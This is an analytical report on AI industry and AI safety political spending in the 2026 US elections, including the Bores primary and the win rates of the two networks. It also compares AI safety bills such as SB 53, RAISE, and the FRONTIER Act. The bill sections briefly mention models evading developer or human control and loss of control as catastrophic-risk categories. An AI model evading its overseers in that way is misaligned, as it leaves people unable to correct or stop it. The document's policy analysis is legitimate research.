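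### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks spent $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their total spending on primaries, on the primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. The district is a heavily Democratic part of Manhattan, and its representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. One candidate was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable AI models.

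In November 2025, Leading the Future named Alex Bores its top target. Neyman (2026), a supporter who had urged people to donate, had expected Bores to say little about AI because few voters cared much about it. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* reports that Bores talked about AI far more after the industry singled him out. Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million on attack ads by late April and more than $8 million by the end of the campaign.

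Reports disagree on how much Public First spent supporting Bores. Sataua and the Bloomberg report both say about $15 million. Subtracting the money spent against Bores from Sledge's total, which comes from election commission records, gives about $13.2 million, the figure HR NEWS reports. The gap between these two figures may come from costs that groups don't have to report as spending on a particular candidate. Leicht uses $19 million. By any of these figures, Public First spent considerably more to help Bores than Leading the Future spent to stop him.

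#### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future's ads mainly attacked Bores over his former employer's government contracts rather than over AI. Bores once worked for Palantir, a data analysis company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. He says he left because of those contracts. According to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale supports the network behind the ads.

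Public First responded with ads that accused "right-wing billionaires" of trying to buy the seat. According to the blog, which discusses only a few ads and is not an authority on campaigns, neither side's ads mentioned the dispute over AI regulation. That choice would make sense, because many Manhattan Democrats already had strong feelings about deportations and billionaires, while few had an opinion on how companies should test new AI models.

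#### Why he lost

On June 23 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent and Bores 35, according to HR NEWS. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was third with 11 percent.

Leading the Future could claim to have beaten Bores, the candidate it most wanted to defeat. He lost by four points, a margin small enough that $8 million of hostile advertising could have decided the race. But Lasher had been the favorite from the start. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg endorsed him, and a super PAC funded by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, more than the AI industry spent against Bores. Endorsements and local money therefore explain the result at least as well as the advertising does.

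Bores thinks the attacks helped him. He told Sledge that the industry's spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI," and many observers agreed that it gave him a chance to run as the industry's enemy. He has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, but Neyman's account from before the vote partly supports it, because the attacks did change what Bores talked about. The attacks may have won him some voters and lost him others, but nobody can say which group was larger without polls taken before and after the ads.

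The result was also not a clear defeat for AI safety, because the seat didn't go to an opponent of AI rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. He had co-sponsored the same AI law (WYSU, 2026), yet Leading the Future didn't target him. Still, the losing candidate was a specialist who would probably have made AI safety his main subject in Congress.

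The victory also cost Leading the Future financial support. After the primary, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named funders, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't donate again.

### Other candidates the networks backed

Public First helped elect two candidates who had written state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, will succeed Nancy Pelosi, who opposed the bill, in the House. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Manny Rutinel won a competitive House seat in Colorado after making his work on AI legislation central to his campaign. The Colorado law he helped write mainly concerns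 discrimination by automated systems, for instance in hiring and lending, so his win is weak evidence about catastrophic risk as a campaign issue.

In a North Carolina primary, the safety network opposed a challenger who was more hostile to the AI industry than the incumbent. Its Democratic arm spent more than $1.6 million in the final week to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Her challenger, Nida Allam, was a progressive county commissioner who had promised to take on the AI lobby. Foushee won narrowly. The Nation (2026) portrayed such races as contests between groups of technology billionaires, in which the billionaires' critics on the left lost. Public First may have cared more about keeping an ally with influence over AI policy than about electing someone angrier at AI companies.

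Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that started in June to counter industry groups, spent more than $1 million against Democratic Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles and Aaron Flint, a Republican House candidate in Montana. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzales-Torres, who beat Gomez. Flint lost too, despite $590,428 from Leading the Future's Republican arm.

#### A Senate seat in South Carolina

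The industry spent more to support Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC that supports data centers, spent $4.8 million on her race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

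Brad Carson of Public First told Miller and colleagues that the result showed "being pro-data center can't help you." That position may have hurt Graham, but she had other problems. Egger recounts in *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers* that she froze on a debate question about Taiwan during the primary. Democrats were also gaining nearly everywhere. The shift from Trump's margin to Andrews's was about 22 points. In its memo *RE* (2026), The Bench, which recruits Democratic candidates, says its Senate candidates in Texas and Kansas outperformed the 2024 result by 25.5 and 21 points. Data centers were also a major issue in Texas, so the comparison doesn't rule out that they mattered, but South Carolina's shift doesn't look so unusual that only AI money could explain it.

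Andrews's technology program included online protections for children and phone-free schools. Like the nickname, these policies addressed everyday complaints rather than loss of control of AI. Donors who care about catastrophic risk can take some comfort from an industry candidate's defeat, but it is weak evidence that South Carolinians were voting for AI safety.

### Why win rates say little

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won (59 percent), compared with 41 of 48 for Leading the Future (85 percent). News organizations hadn't yet called two of Leading the Future's races when Bloomberg published the count. The same gap could have appeared even if the money had no effect, so it doesn't show that the industry's money worked better.

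Suppose that candidates in safe seats win 98 percent of the time and that, in a year that favors Democrats, Democrats win 75 percent of competitive races and Republicans win 25 percent. Network A backs 48 candidates, mostly in safe seats, and Network B backs 17, mostly in competitive races. Assume that neither network changes any votes. The chances and the mix of seats in this table are invented.

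| Type of race | Chance of winning | Network A: candidates | A: expected wins | Network B: candidates | B: expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seat | 98% | 38 | 37.2 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Competitive, Democrat | 75% | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Competitive, Republican | 25% | 8 | 2.0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 48 | 40.7 (85%) | 17 | 9.9 (58%) |

The expected results almost match the actual ones. If Network B had backed Democrats in all 12 of its competitive races, it could have expected 13.9 wins, or 82 percent, without spending any more skillfully. If B's spending had instead raised each competitive candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points, it could have expected only 0.6 more wins. That would have raised its win rate to 62 percent, still far below that of a network whose spending had no effect.

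Actual election results show the same effect of party. The Bench, a group that backs only Democrats and has no particular focus on AI, reported in a memo that 15 of its 16 candidates had won or were leading the day after the election. That is a higher rate than either AI network's. The Bench also says its candidates outperformed other Democrats in similar districts, which is better evidence than a win rate. A similar comparison for the AI networks would show whether their candidates did better than comparable candidates from the same party.

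Seat counts also don't show how much each race cost. White, in *Election results*, examined primary spending by crypto and AI super PACs combined in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80, but 28 percent of the dollars went to the losing side because some defeats were very expensive. Public First spent between a fifth and a quarter of its total on Bores. Leading the Future's score of 41 out of 48 leaves out Bores's defeat because it counts only candidates the network supported.

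#### What money in safe seats can buy

Backing candidates who would win anyway can still be useful to Leading the Future. The group mainly wants to stop or weaken laws, which is easier in Congress than passing them. A grateful member may agree to a meeting or ask for a change to a bill.

Some politicians who are grateful for the network's support evidently still disagree with it, though its spending may have gained it access to them. The network spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids."

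### Did candidates take opposite sides?

Very few of the 2026 contests pass the fourth check, on opposing campaign positions, where AI safety is concerned.

In New York, both leading candidates supported the same safety law. In Michigan, where El-Sayed and Rogers competed for a Senate seat, both wanted to slow AI development. Campaign spending didn't divide along party lines either. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $259,574 supporting Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, while the Republican arm of Public First, the pro-safety group, spent $857,426 supporting his opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by about five points.

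Some Democrats did mention the gravest risks. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology leaders of building bunkers even as they warned that their own products risked "human extinction." But one candidate raising the subject doesn't show that he and his opponent disagreed about it.

Data centers came closer to becoming a partisan campaign issue. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican in a competitive House race, told voters that the country "simply can't afford to slow down the buildout," according to The New Republic's *Trump? Diesel? ICE? Corruption? All of Those*. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown centered his successful Senate campaign against the Republican Jon Husted on opposition to data centers. Egger quotes a memo in which the Republicans' Senate committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck."

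Elsewhere, candidates mostly competed over who disliked data centers more. The Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, called his Democratic opponent "Data Center David" Crowley, nearly the same insult that a Democrat used against Graham in South Carolina. Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'* cites a report that the differences between Tiffany and Crowley on data centers were minor. Both wanted data centers to pay for their own electricity and nearby residents to have a say.

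Ballot measures let people vote on data centers without choosing a party. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures, while the Bloomberg report says that 43 cities voted to restrict them. Either result is lopsided and would be hard to get without many Republican votes, but none of the measures was about AI safety.

### Can more money do harm?

The next campaign may have far more money for AI safety. In *The Flood*, written in the summer of 2026, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when those companies go public. Many of them care about AI safety and may want to spend on politics. They will find few organizations ready to use their money, chiefly Public First and a connected advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

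Leicht thinks that giving more money to so few groups would provoke counterspending, and that past a certain point each extra million would mostly bring out more opposition. When one network endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to stop that candidate, both to keep an advocate out of Congress and to prove that its own money works better. It can spend much less than the first network and still do a lot of damage by drawing attention to where the candidate's money comes from.

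He also thinks concentrated money discourages candidates from talking about AI. Some politicians have watched AI donors turn a race into a fight about AI and have decided to avoid the subject. Leicht says congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position. Safety groups add to the pressure when they punish compromise. After Trahan and Obernolte published their draft bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against Trahan, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. The ads attacked the bill's preemption of state laws and didn't mention its safety rules. Another lawmaker willing to accept preemption in exchange for safety rules might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

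Leicht thinks money is much better at getting politicians to care about AI safety than at getting them elected. Once a group has found a message that suits a politician, further spending has less effect because so many other factors decide an election. His remedy is therefore a wider range of groups, with separate organizations for national security conservatives, pro-technology moderates and left-wing populists, among others. If safety money supported people across the political spectrum, no party would gain much by campaigning against it.

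#### Reasons to concentrate the money

Leicht summarizes the case for a single strong network as a claim that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and that no Democrat can win against labor unions and child safety groups. On this argument, safety donors should therefore join that coalition and fund one strategy. He replies that nobody yet knows which AI policy is best, so a united movement might succeed in passing a bad law.

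Political operatives also defend what Public First did in New York, arguing that if it had left Bores to face the attacks alone, Leading the Future would have gained a reputation like Fairshake's for being able to end a career. The industry's network later lost donors and stayed out of most contested races, which gives this defense some support. But public anger over data centers was growing at the same time and might have caused the same retreat. The order of events also matters for Leicht's warning about counterspending. Leading the Future attacked first, so the clearest example of counterspending in 2026 is safety money responding to industry money.

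Leicht's claim about silence was more convincing in July than in the fall. The rush of AI proposals after Trump's hoax posts suggests that fear of the industry's money was easy to overcome once AI was in the news. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress will be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. Leicht might still be right about harder choices, since a candidate who can safely call AI dangerous may still face hostile ads from one side or the other for taking a clear position on preemption.

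Having more groups may also not prevent counterspending. Reporters can trace donors to super PACs, and if the same few hundred employees of AI companies funded ten of them, an opponent could describe all ten as a single operation. The plan depends on donors who really disagree. Leicht says they do, on questions as basic as whether companies should release their most capable models or keep them internal.

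#### Plans for 2028

Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance plans to oppose industry-backed candidates, according to UA.News. Carson told Miller and colleagues that AI safety would be a litmus test for politicians of both parties in 2028. Conway, who gave up on Leading the Future, has started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

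Stan reports that in October 2026 Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The president of Altman's company was among the biggest donors to Leading the Future.

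## From public concern to written policy

Ben McAdams, one of the candidates the AI industry's network spent most to elect, wants federal guardrails for AI. Alex Bores, whom the same network campaigned against, could call for them too without changing any of his positions. Both can use the word "guardrails" because it doesn't commit them to any particular law. Legislators can't vote on guardrails until someone makes the proposal much more specific, and most of the disagreement over AI safety appears at that stage.

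### Five levels of policy content

A promise about AI can contain up to five things, and people usually find each one harder to agree on than the one before.

1. A value is something people care about, such as keeping people safe.
2. A goal is an outcome that someone could later check, such as that no AI system helps anyone build a biological weapon.
3. An instrument is what the government would do to reach the goal. It might require tests, make companies publish safety plans, license developers or forbid some kinds of research.
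4. A coverage threshold determines who has to obey, usually by the size of the AI system or of the company.
5. Enforcement means that somebody checks whether companies comply and can punish those that don't.

Politicians lose few supporters at the first two levels. At the third, people who share a goal start to disagree about how to reach it, and at the fourth, the rule applies to particular companies. A proposal without the last three levels gives officials nothing to carry out. More detail doesn't necessarily make a policy better, though, since a legislature can write a precise law that does nothing useful.

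### From "guardrails" to a California law

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, its author, Scott Wiener, described it as "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk." That description covers the value behind the law and, loosely, its goal.

The statute makes the goal much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most capable models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its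 developer or user. This definition would not cover mass unemployment or a million small frauds.

The law relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers have to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a report with each new model. They also have to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not set a maximum level of risk for models, so a company could write an undemanding plan and follow it.

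Coverage depends on the amount of computing used in training and the developer's revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Performing that many would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each do a million billion operations per second. A large developer is one that has trained such a model, or started to, and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller companies that pass the computing threshold must still publish reports on their models and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

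Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, reflected the same value as SB 53 and had much the same goal. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass-casualty harm. Newsom vetoed it but signed SB 53. A voter who knew only that Wiener wanted guardrails would not have understood what the dispute was about.

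### Laws with the same name and a halt without an end

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, changed just as much but kept its name. The version both chambers passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

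Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law replaces much of the text with California's rules, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Politicians who say they support "the RAISE Act" may therefore prefer either version.

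The bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would stop companies from building new AI data centers and restrict exports of computing equipment to countries without comparable protections. The construction halt is easy to understand, but the bill is much less specific about how it would end. Construction could resume once Congress had passed laws making AI safe, sharing its economic gains with workers, and protecting communities from higher bills and environmental damage. Those conditions are mostly values and goals, so Congress would have to negotiate the policies for meeting them. The moratorium could last indefinitely if Congress never agreed.

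Two bipartisan bills are more specific about safety itself. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million the previous year. It would fine companies up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast.

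### The Trahan and Obernolte draft

On June 4, 2026, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the most complete federal proposal and the one that most divided people who care about AI safety. The 269-page draft also dealt with job forecasts, school curricula and fraud, but the disagreement was over its first part.

#### What it offered

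The draft would have applied rules like California's across the country and added several that California lacked. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk, covering both internal use and public release. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. Employees retaliated against for reporting violations could have gotten their jobs back with double back pay.

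The biggest addition was a system of outside audits, which would take place twice a year, according to Tech Times. Each large developer would have had to hire an "independent verification organization," a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department. The auditors would check whether a company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The second check would have closed the main gap in California's law. An obvious weakness was that companies would choose and pay their own auditors, and the draft shielded auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had approved. But the federal office could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for that office, which had $15 million.

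#### What it would have taken from the states

In return, states would have been barred for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. They could still have regulated how people use AI, and their general laws on civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and liability would have stayed in force.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists two California laws that would have been wholly or partly overridden, one that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and one on marking AI-generated images, audio and video. It also lists the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which would have been "federalized," meaning that similar federal rules would replace them while state attorneys general kept a role in enforcement. Critics saw little difference between federalizing a state law and abolishing it.

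#### Why safety groups opposed it

Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First, argued that state legislators had been a backstop for twenty years while Congress stalled. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, he said restricting them would be "a generational mistake." The head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, likewise welcomed serious regulation but rejected any limit on the states.

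The largest developers already had to obey California's law, so the draft's real safety gains were the audits, the larger fines, the stronger protection for employees and the federal money. Its drawback was that for three years, a long time for people worried about catastrophe, no state could respond with tougher development rules if a new danger appeared and Congress did nothing.

Leicht points out that safety groups had joined child safety campaigners, unions and populists of both parties to defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Most of those partners would never accept preemption in exchange for audits of a few AI companies, because the audits did nothing for their own causes. A safety group that accepted the deal would also have had to break with them.

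#### The case that they were wrong

Leicht, who says he liked the draft, thinks its safety gains were clearly real and that the groups should have treated the choice as difficult. He grants that the bill probably wouldn't have passed anyway. He is more worried that the attacks on Trahan will discourage other lawmakers from proposing compromises.

The ads against her are hard to defend on the merits. They presented preemption as a danger to children, yet the draft let states regulate how chatbots treat children and let families sue. But the opponents reasonably worried about where development ends and use begins. If a state required companies to train chatbots not to encourage suicide, a company could argue that the rule governed development and was therefore void.

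Whether the groups were wrong to hold out depends on what came next, and so far the evidence is mixed.

### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of the June draft but is a separate bill. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 with the same four cosponsors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes rules that get stricter as companies get bigger. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must report on its models and disclose incidents, even if it has no revenue. Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed auditor to assess them continuously.

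Unlike the June draft, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 90 days on finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could renew the order with a new finding. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis published by the Canary Institute, praises the sponsors for closing loopholes. It notes that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. They would also have to report a loss of control or a theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), even if nobody got hurt. California's law counts those events only when they cause death or injury.

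The June draft was better in other ways. The FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers or fund the new office that would run the system. Only the auditors of the roughly five largest companies would have to report an imminent danger to the secretary. The office could demand reports but could not subpoena documents to check them.

| Measure | Who faces the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
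|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| June draft | Over $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Over 10²⁶ operations, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | 72 hours | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
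| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million in training costs and $500 million earned from the system | 15 days | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

Daily fines add up faster, but they are still small for companies this size. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue ignores its own safety plan for 30 days. In California, a court might treat that as one violation and impose a fine of at most $1 million. The FRONTIER Act would allow $30 million, about 13 hours of the company's revenue.

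#### A detailed bill with a vague standard

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes specific figures but is vague about how safe a model has to be. Licensed auditors would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

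That definition could be very permissive. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in economic benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes easily. Few people would accept that risk for the expected benefit, and an auditor might not either, but the definition would give the company a good argument. Regulators could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments later.

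Officials could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it. That is a serious flaw if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

#### Did holding out work?

The offer on preemption improved, but the change did more for the safety groups' allies than for AI safety. The June draft would have overridden any state law aimed at the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act forbids new state obligations in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. California's rule on training data would probably survive. But state AI safety laws cover those same three areas, and the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in their summary. They give no expiry date for the restriction there. Some critics still attack the bill for a three-year freeze on state laws, but that freeze was in the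 June draft.

Trahan's November 19 outline went much further. It would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Someone would still have to decide what "more protective" means, a question Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. If a state required reports within 24 hours but imposed smaller fines than the federal law, each side could call the other's rule weaker.

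The groups that held out can claim some credit. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, attributed the better bill partly to "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But other events in between might have improved the offer even without any advertisements against Trahan. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days before the bill appeared, and another sponsor, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited it as the reason companies shouldn't keep such incidents private. Democrats then won Congress, which gave Trahan less need to compromise.

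Neither proposal is law, and the June draft remains only in the bills based on it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, and lists no further action through early September. Saxena reported that Obernolte had told an industry conference he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and had not released the new text. Lieu was drafting a competing bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and said he would reject any federal law that stopped states from going further. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress takes office in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

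### What six candidates asked for

Most candidates gave far less detail. Pairing a Democrat with a Republican in a similar position helps make a comparison of the parties fair. Three such pairs from 2026 are the opponents in Michigan's Senate race, two candidates who had written detailed proposals, and two who still wanted rules although the industry's network had supported them.

| Candidate | Pair | What the candidate asked for | Most specific level |
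|---|---|---|---|
| Abdul El-Sayed (D) | Michigan Senate race | A halt to frontier research, and an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration | Enforcement, in outline |
| Mike Rogers (R) | Michigan Senate race | A slowdown so the government can add stricter protections | Goal |
| Elijah Manley (D) | Written proposal | Safety tests before release, with power to block a model | Enforcement |
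| Doug Fiefia (R) | Written proposal | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers at the largest developers | Coverage |
| Ben McAdams (D) | Industry support | Federal guardrails | Value |
| Byron Donalds (R) | Industry support | Freedom for states to make AI rules | Goal |

Each rating is based on the candidate's best-known statement or proposal, so their full platform might earn a higher rating. All six candidates wanted some kind of AI rule, which makes them more specific than a typical candidate, and six people are too few to show how the parties differ. Still, the two with written proposals are closer to each other than to the vaguer members of their own parties.

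Elijah Manley's campaign for a House seat in South Florida shows that a candidate without any power in Congress can still propose detailed policy. His *AI Safety* platform would apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on training. Before release, they would have to test their most capable models for four dangers: helping with biological or chemical weapons, enabling large cyberattacks, escaping human control, and speeding up the development of more dangerous systems. A federal agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. The government would set standards for outside evaluators and could assign them so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones, which would fix the weakness in the June draft's audits.

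Even this platform leaves some details unspecified. Companies would have to report incidents within "a short, fixed deadline," and fines would rise with global revenue by an unstated percentage. Several of its ideas resemble a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, which the campaign cites. That framework covered companies with AI revenue over $500 million and would let the government block models that failed independent tests. Some of the detail in campaign platforms may therefore come from the industry they would regulate, though that isn't necessarily bad.

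Candidates for governor had much more precise plans for data centers than most of these six had for AI. Amy Acton's demands in Ohio covered utility costs, union labor and the choice of land. Governors already deal with permits, power rates and tax breaks, so their advisers know what to ask for. No state has similar experience deciding whether an AI model is safe to release.

### What kind of rules people prefer

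Voters could in principle fill some of the gaps, but most polls ask only whether they want regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Lundgren and Tallberg tested which kinds of regulation people prefer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, about 2,000 in each country.

Respondents saw nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. The proposals varied in their aim (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and in whether the rules would be national or international. The researchers assigned these features at random so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

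Whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation had the largest effect on people's choices. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety, roughly 56 percent against 44. Their preferences for governments and for international rules were only about a quarter as large. These figures slightly understate the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so people chose on other grounds. Where the aims differed, about 60 percent must have picked safety, a clear majority but far below the 80 percent of Americans who told Gallup they would accept slower development in exchange for rules.

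Americans were among those who favored safety most strongly. They also preferred government rules to rules written by technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China the preference for safety was too weak to be statistically reliable, and Brazilians slightly preferred to let firms write the rules.

Across the seven countries, support for government authority depended on how risky and unpredictable people thought AI was, and how badly they expected it to affect them. Support was no higher on the left than on the right, although the researchers had predicted it would be. This fits the small party gaps in American polls, though the study measured views on equality, ownership and the role of government, not party loyalty. It fits less well with Jacobson and colleagues' survey of state legislators, in which Republicans were much less supportive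 of formal regulation.

About 39 percent of respondents failed a strict attention check, but leaving them out barely changed the results. The study included no questions about catastrophic risk, which is the bigger limitation for AI safety. It also covered aims and who writes the rules, but not thresholds, deadlines or fines. Even the less popular options got average ratings above the neutral point, so a politician who picked any of them would be unlikely to offend most voters.

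### Why politicians stay vague

In 1972 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle worked out when a vague candidate should beat a clear one. He treated a vague promise as a lottery over the policies it might turn into. Whether voters like the lottery depends on how they feel about risk.

A vague promise helps a candidate when voters would rather gamble on getting their favorite policy than settle for a compromise. Suppose 35 percent of voters want a pause on advanced AI, 35 percent want only light disclosure rules, and 30 percent want audits. Everyone values their favorite policy at 10, and the first two groups value audits at 2 and each other's favorite at 0. One candidate promises audits. The other promises "guardrails," which voters think are equally likely to mean a pause or light disclosure. The first two groups value the vague promise at 5, the average of 10 and 0, and audits at only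 2, so the vague candidate wins with 70 percent. If those groups instead valued audits at 6, they would prefer the clear candidate, who would win everyone's vote.

Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling tested such ideas in 2009 with experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They found that vague positions did not drive voters away and sometimes attracted them, particularly voters who were unsure what policy they wanted. Vagueness worked even better when respondents knew the candidates' parties. People assumed a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them but didn't assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party.

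This strategy suits AI because so many voters know little about it. The experiments also suggest that a party split could make AI policy vaguer. If AI safety became a Democratic cause, Democratic candidates could promise "guardrails" and rely more on Democratic voters to read their own preferences into the word. In a primary, where the candidates all belong to the same party, they have more reason to be specific.

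The two donor networks give politicians another reason to avoid exact positions, as Trahan and Bores found when they put theirs in writing. McAdams's guardrails give neither network much to attack.

Candidates sometimes have good reason to be vague, however. A candidate who promised in 2026 to regulate every model above 10²⁶ operations might take office and find that smaller models had become just as dangerous. Legislatures often write the goal and the penalties into law and let an agency update the technical thresholds, and a candidate can sensibly do the same.

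People who work on AI safety also give politicians conflicting advice. Leicht thinks the movement has "no stable ask." The donors he describes disagree about whether companies should release their most capable models and whether the government should take over the companies. A candidate who took detailed advice from one of these camps could expect criticism from another.

Leicht overstates the problem in the case of milder rules. The California and New York laws, the FRONTIER Act, Fiefia's bill and Manley's platform all include published safety plans and incident reports. Manley's platform also includes outside audits or evaluations, as do both federal proposals by Obernolte and Trahan. A candidate who wants to make a specific promise could copy those provisions now. The movement has no similar agreement on whether to accept preemption in exchange for them, or whether they would be enough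 without a pause.

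## How experts deal with advocates who lack policy detail

On September 3, 2026, Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He had a cosponsor, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that he had not yet released the bill's full text. People who work on AI safety are familiar with this situation, in which someone with a large audience agrees with them that AI could kill everyone and demands that companies stop, but offers no law that an official could carry out.

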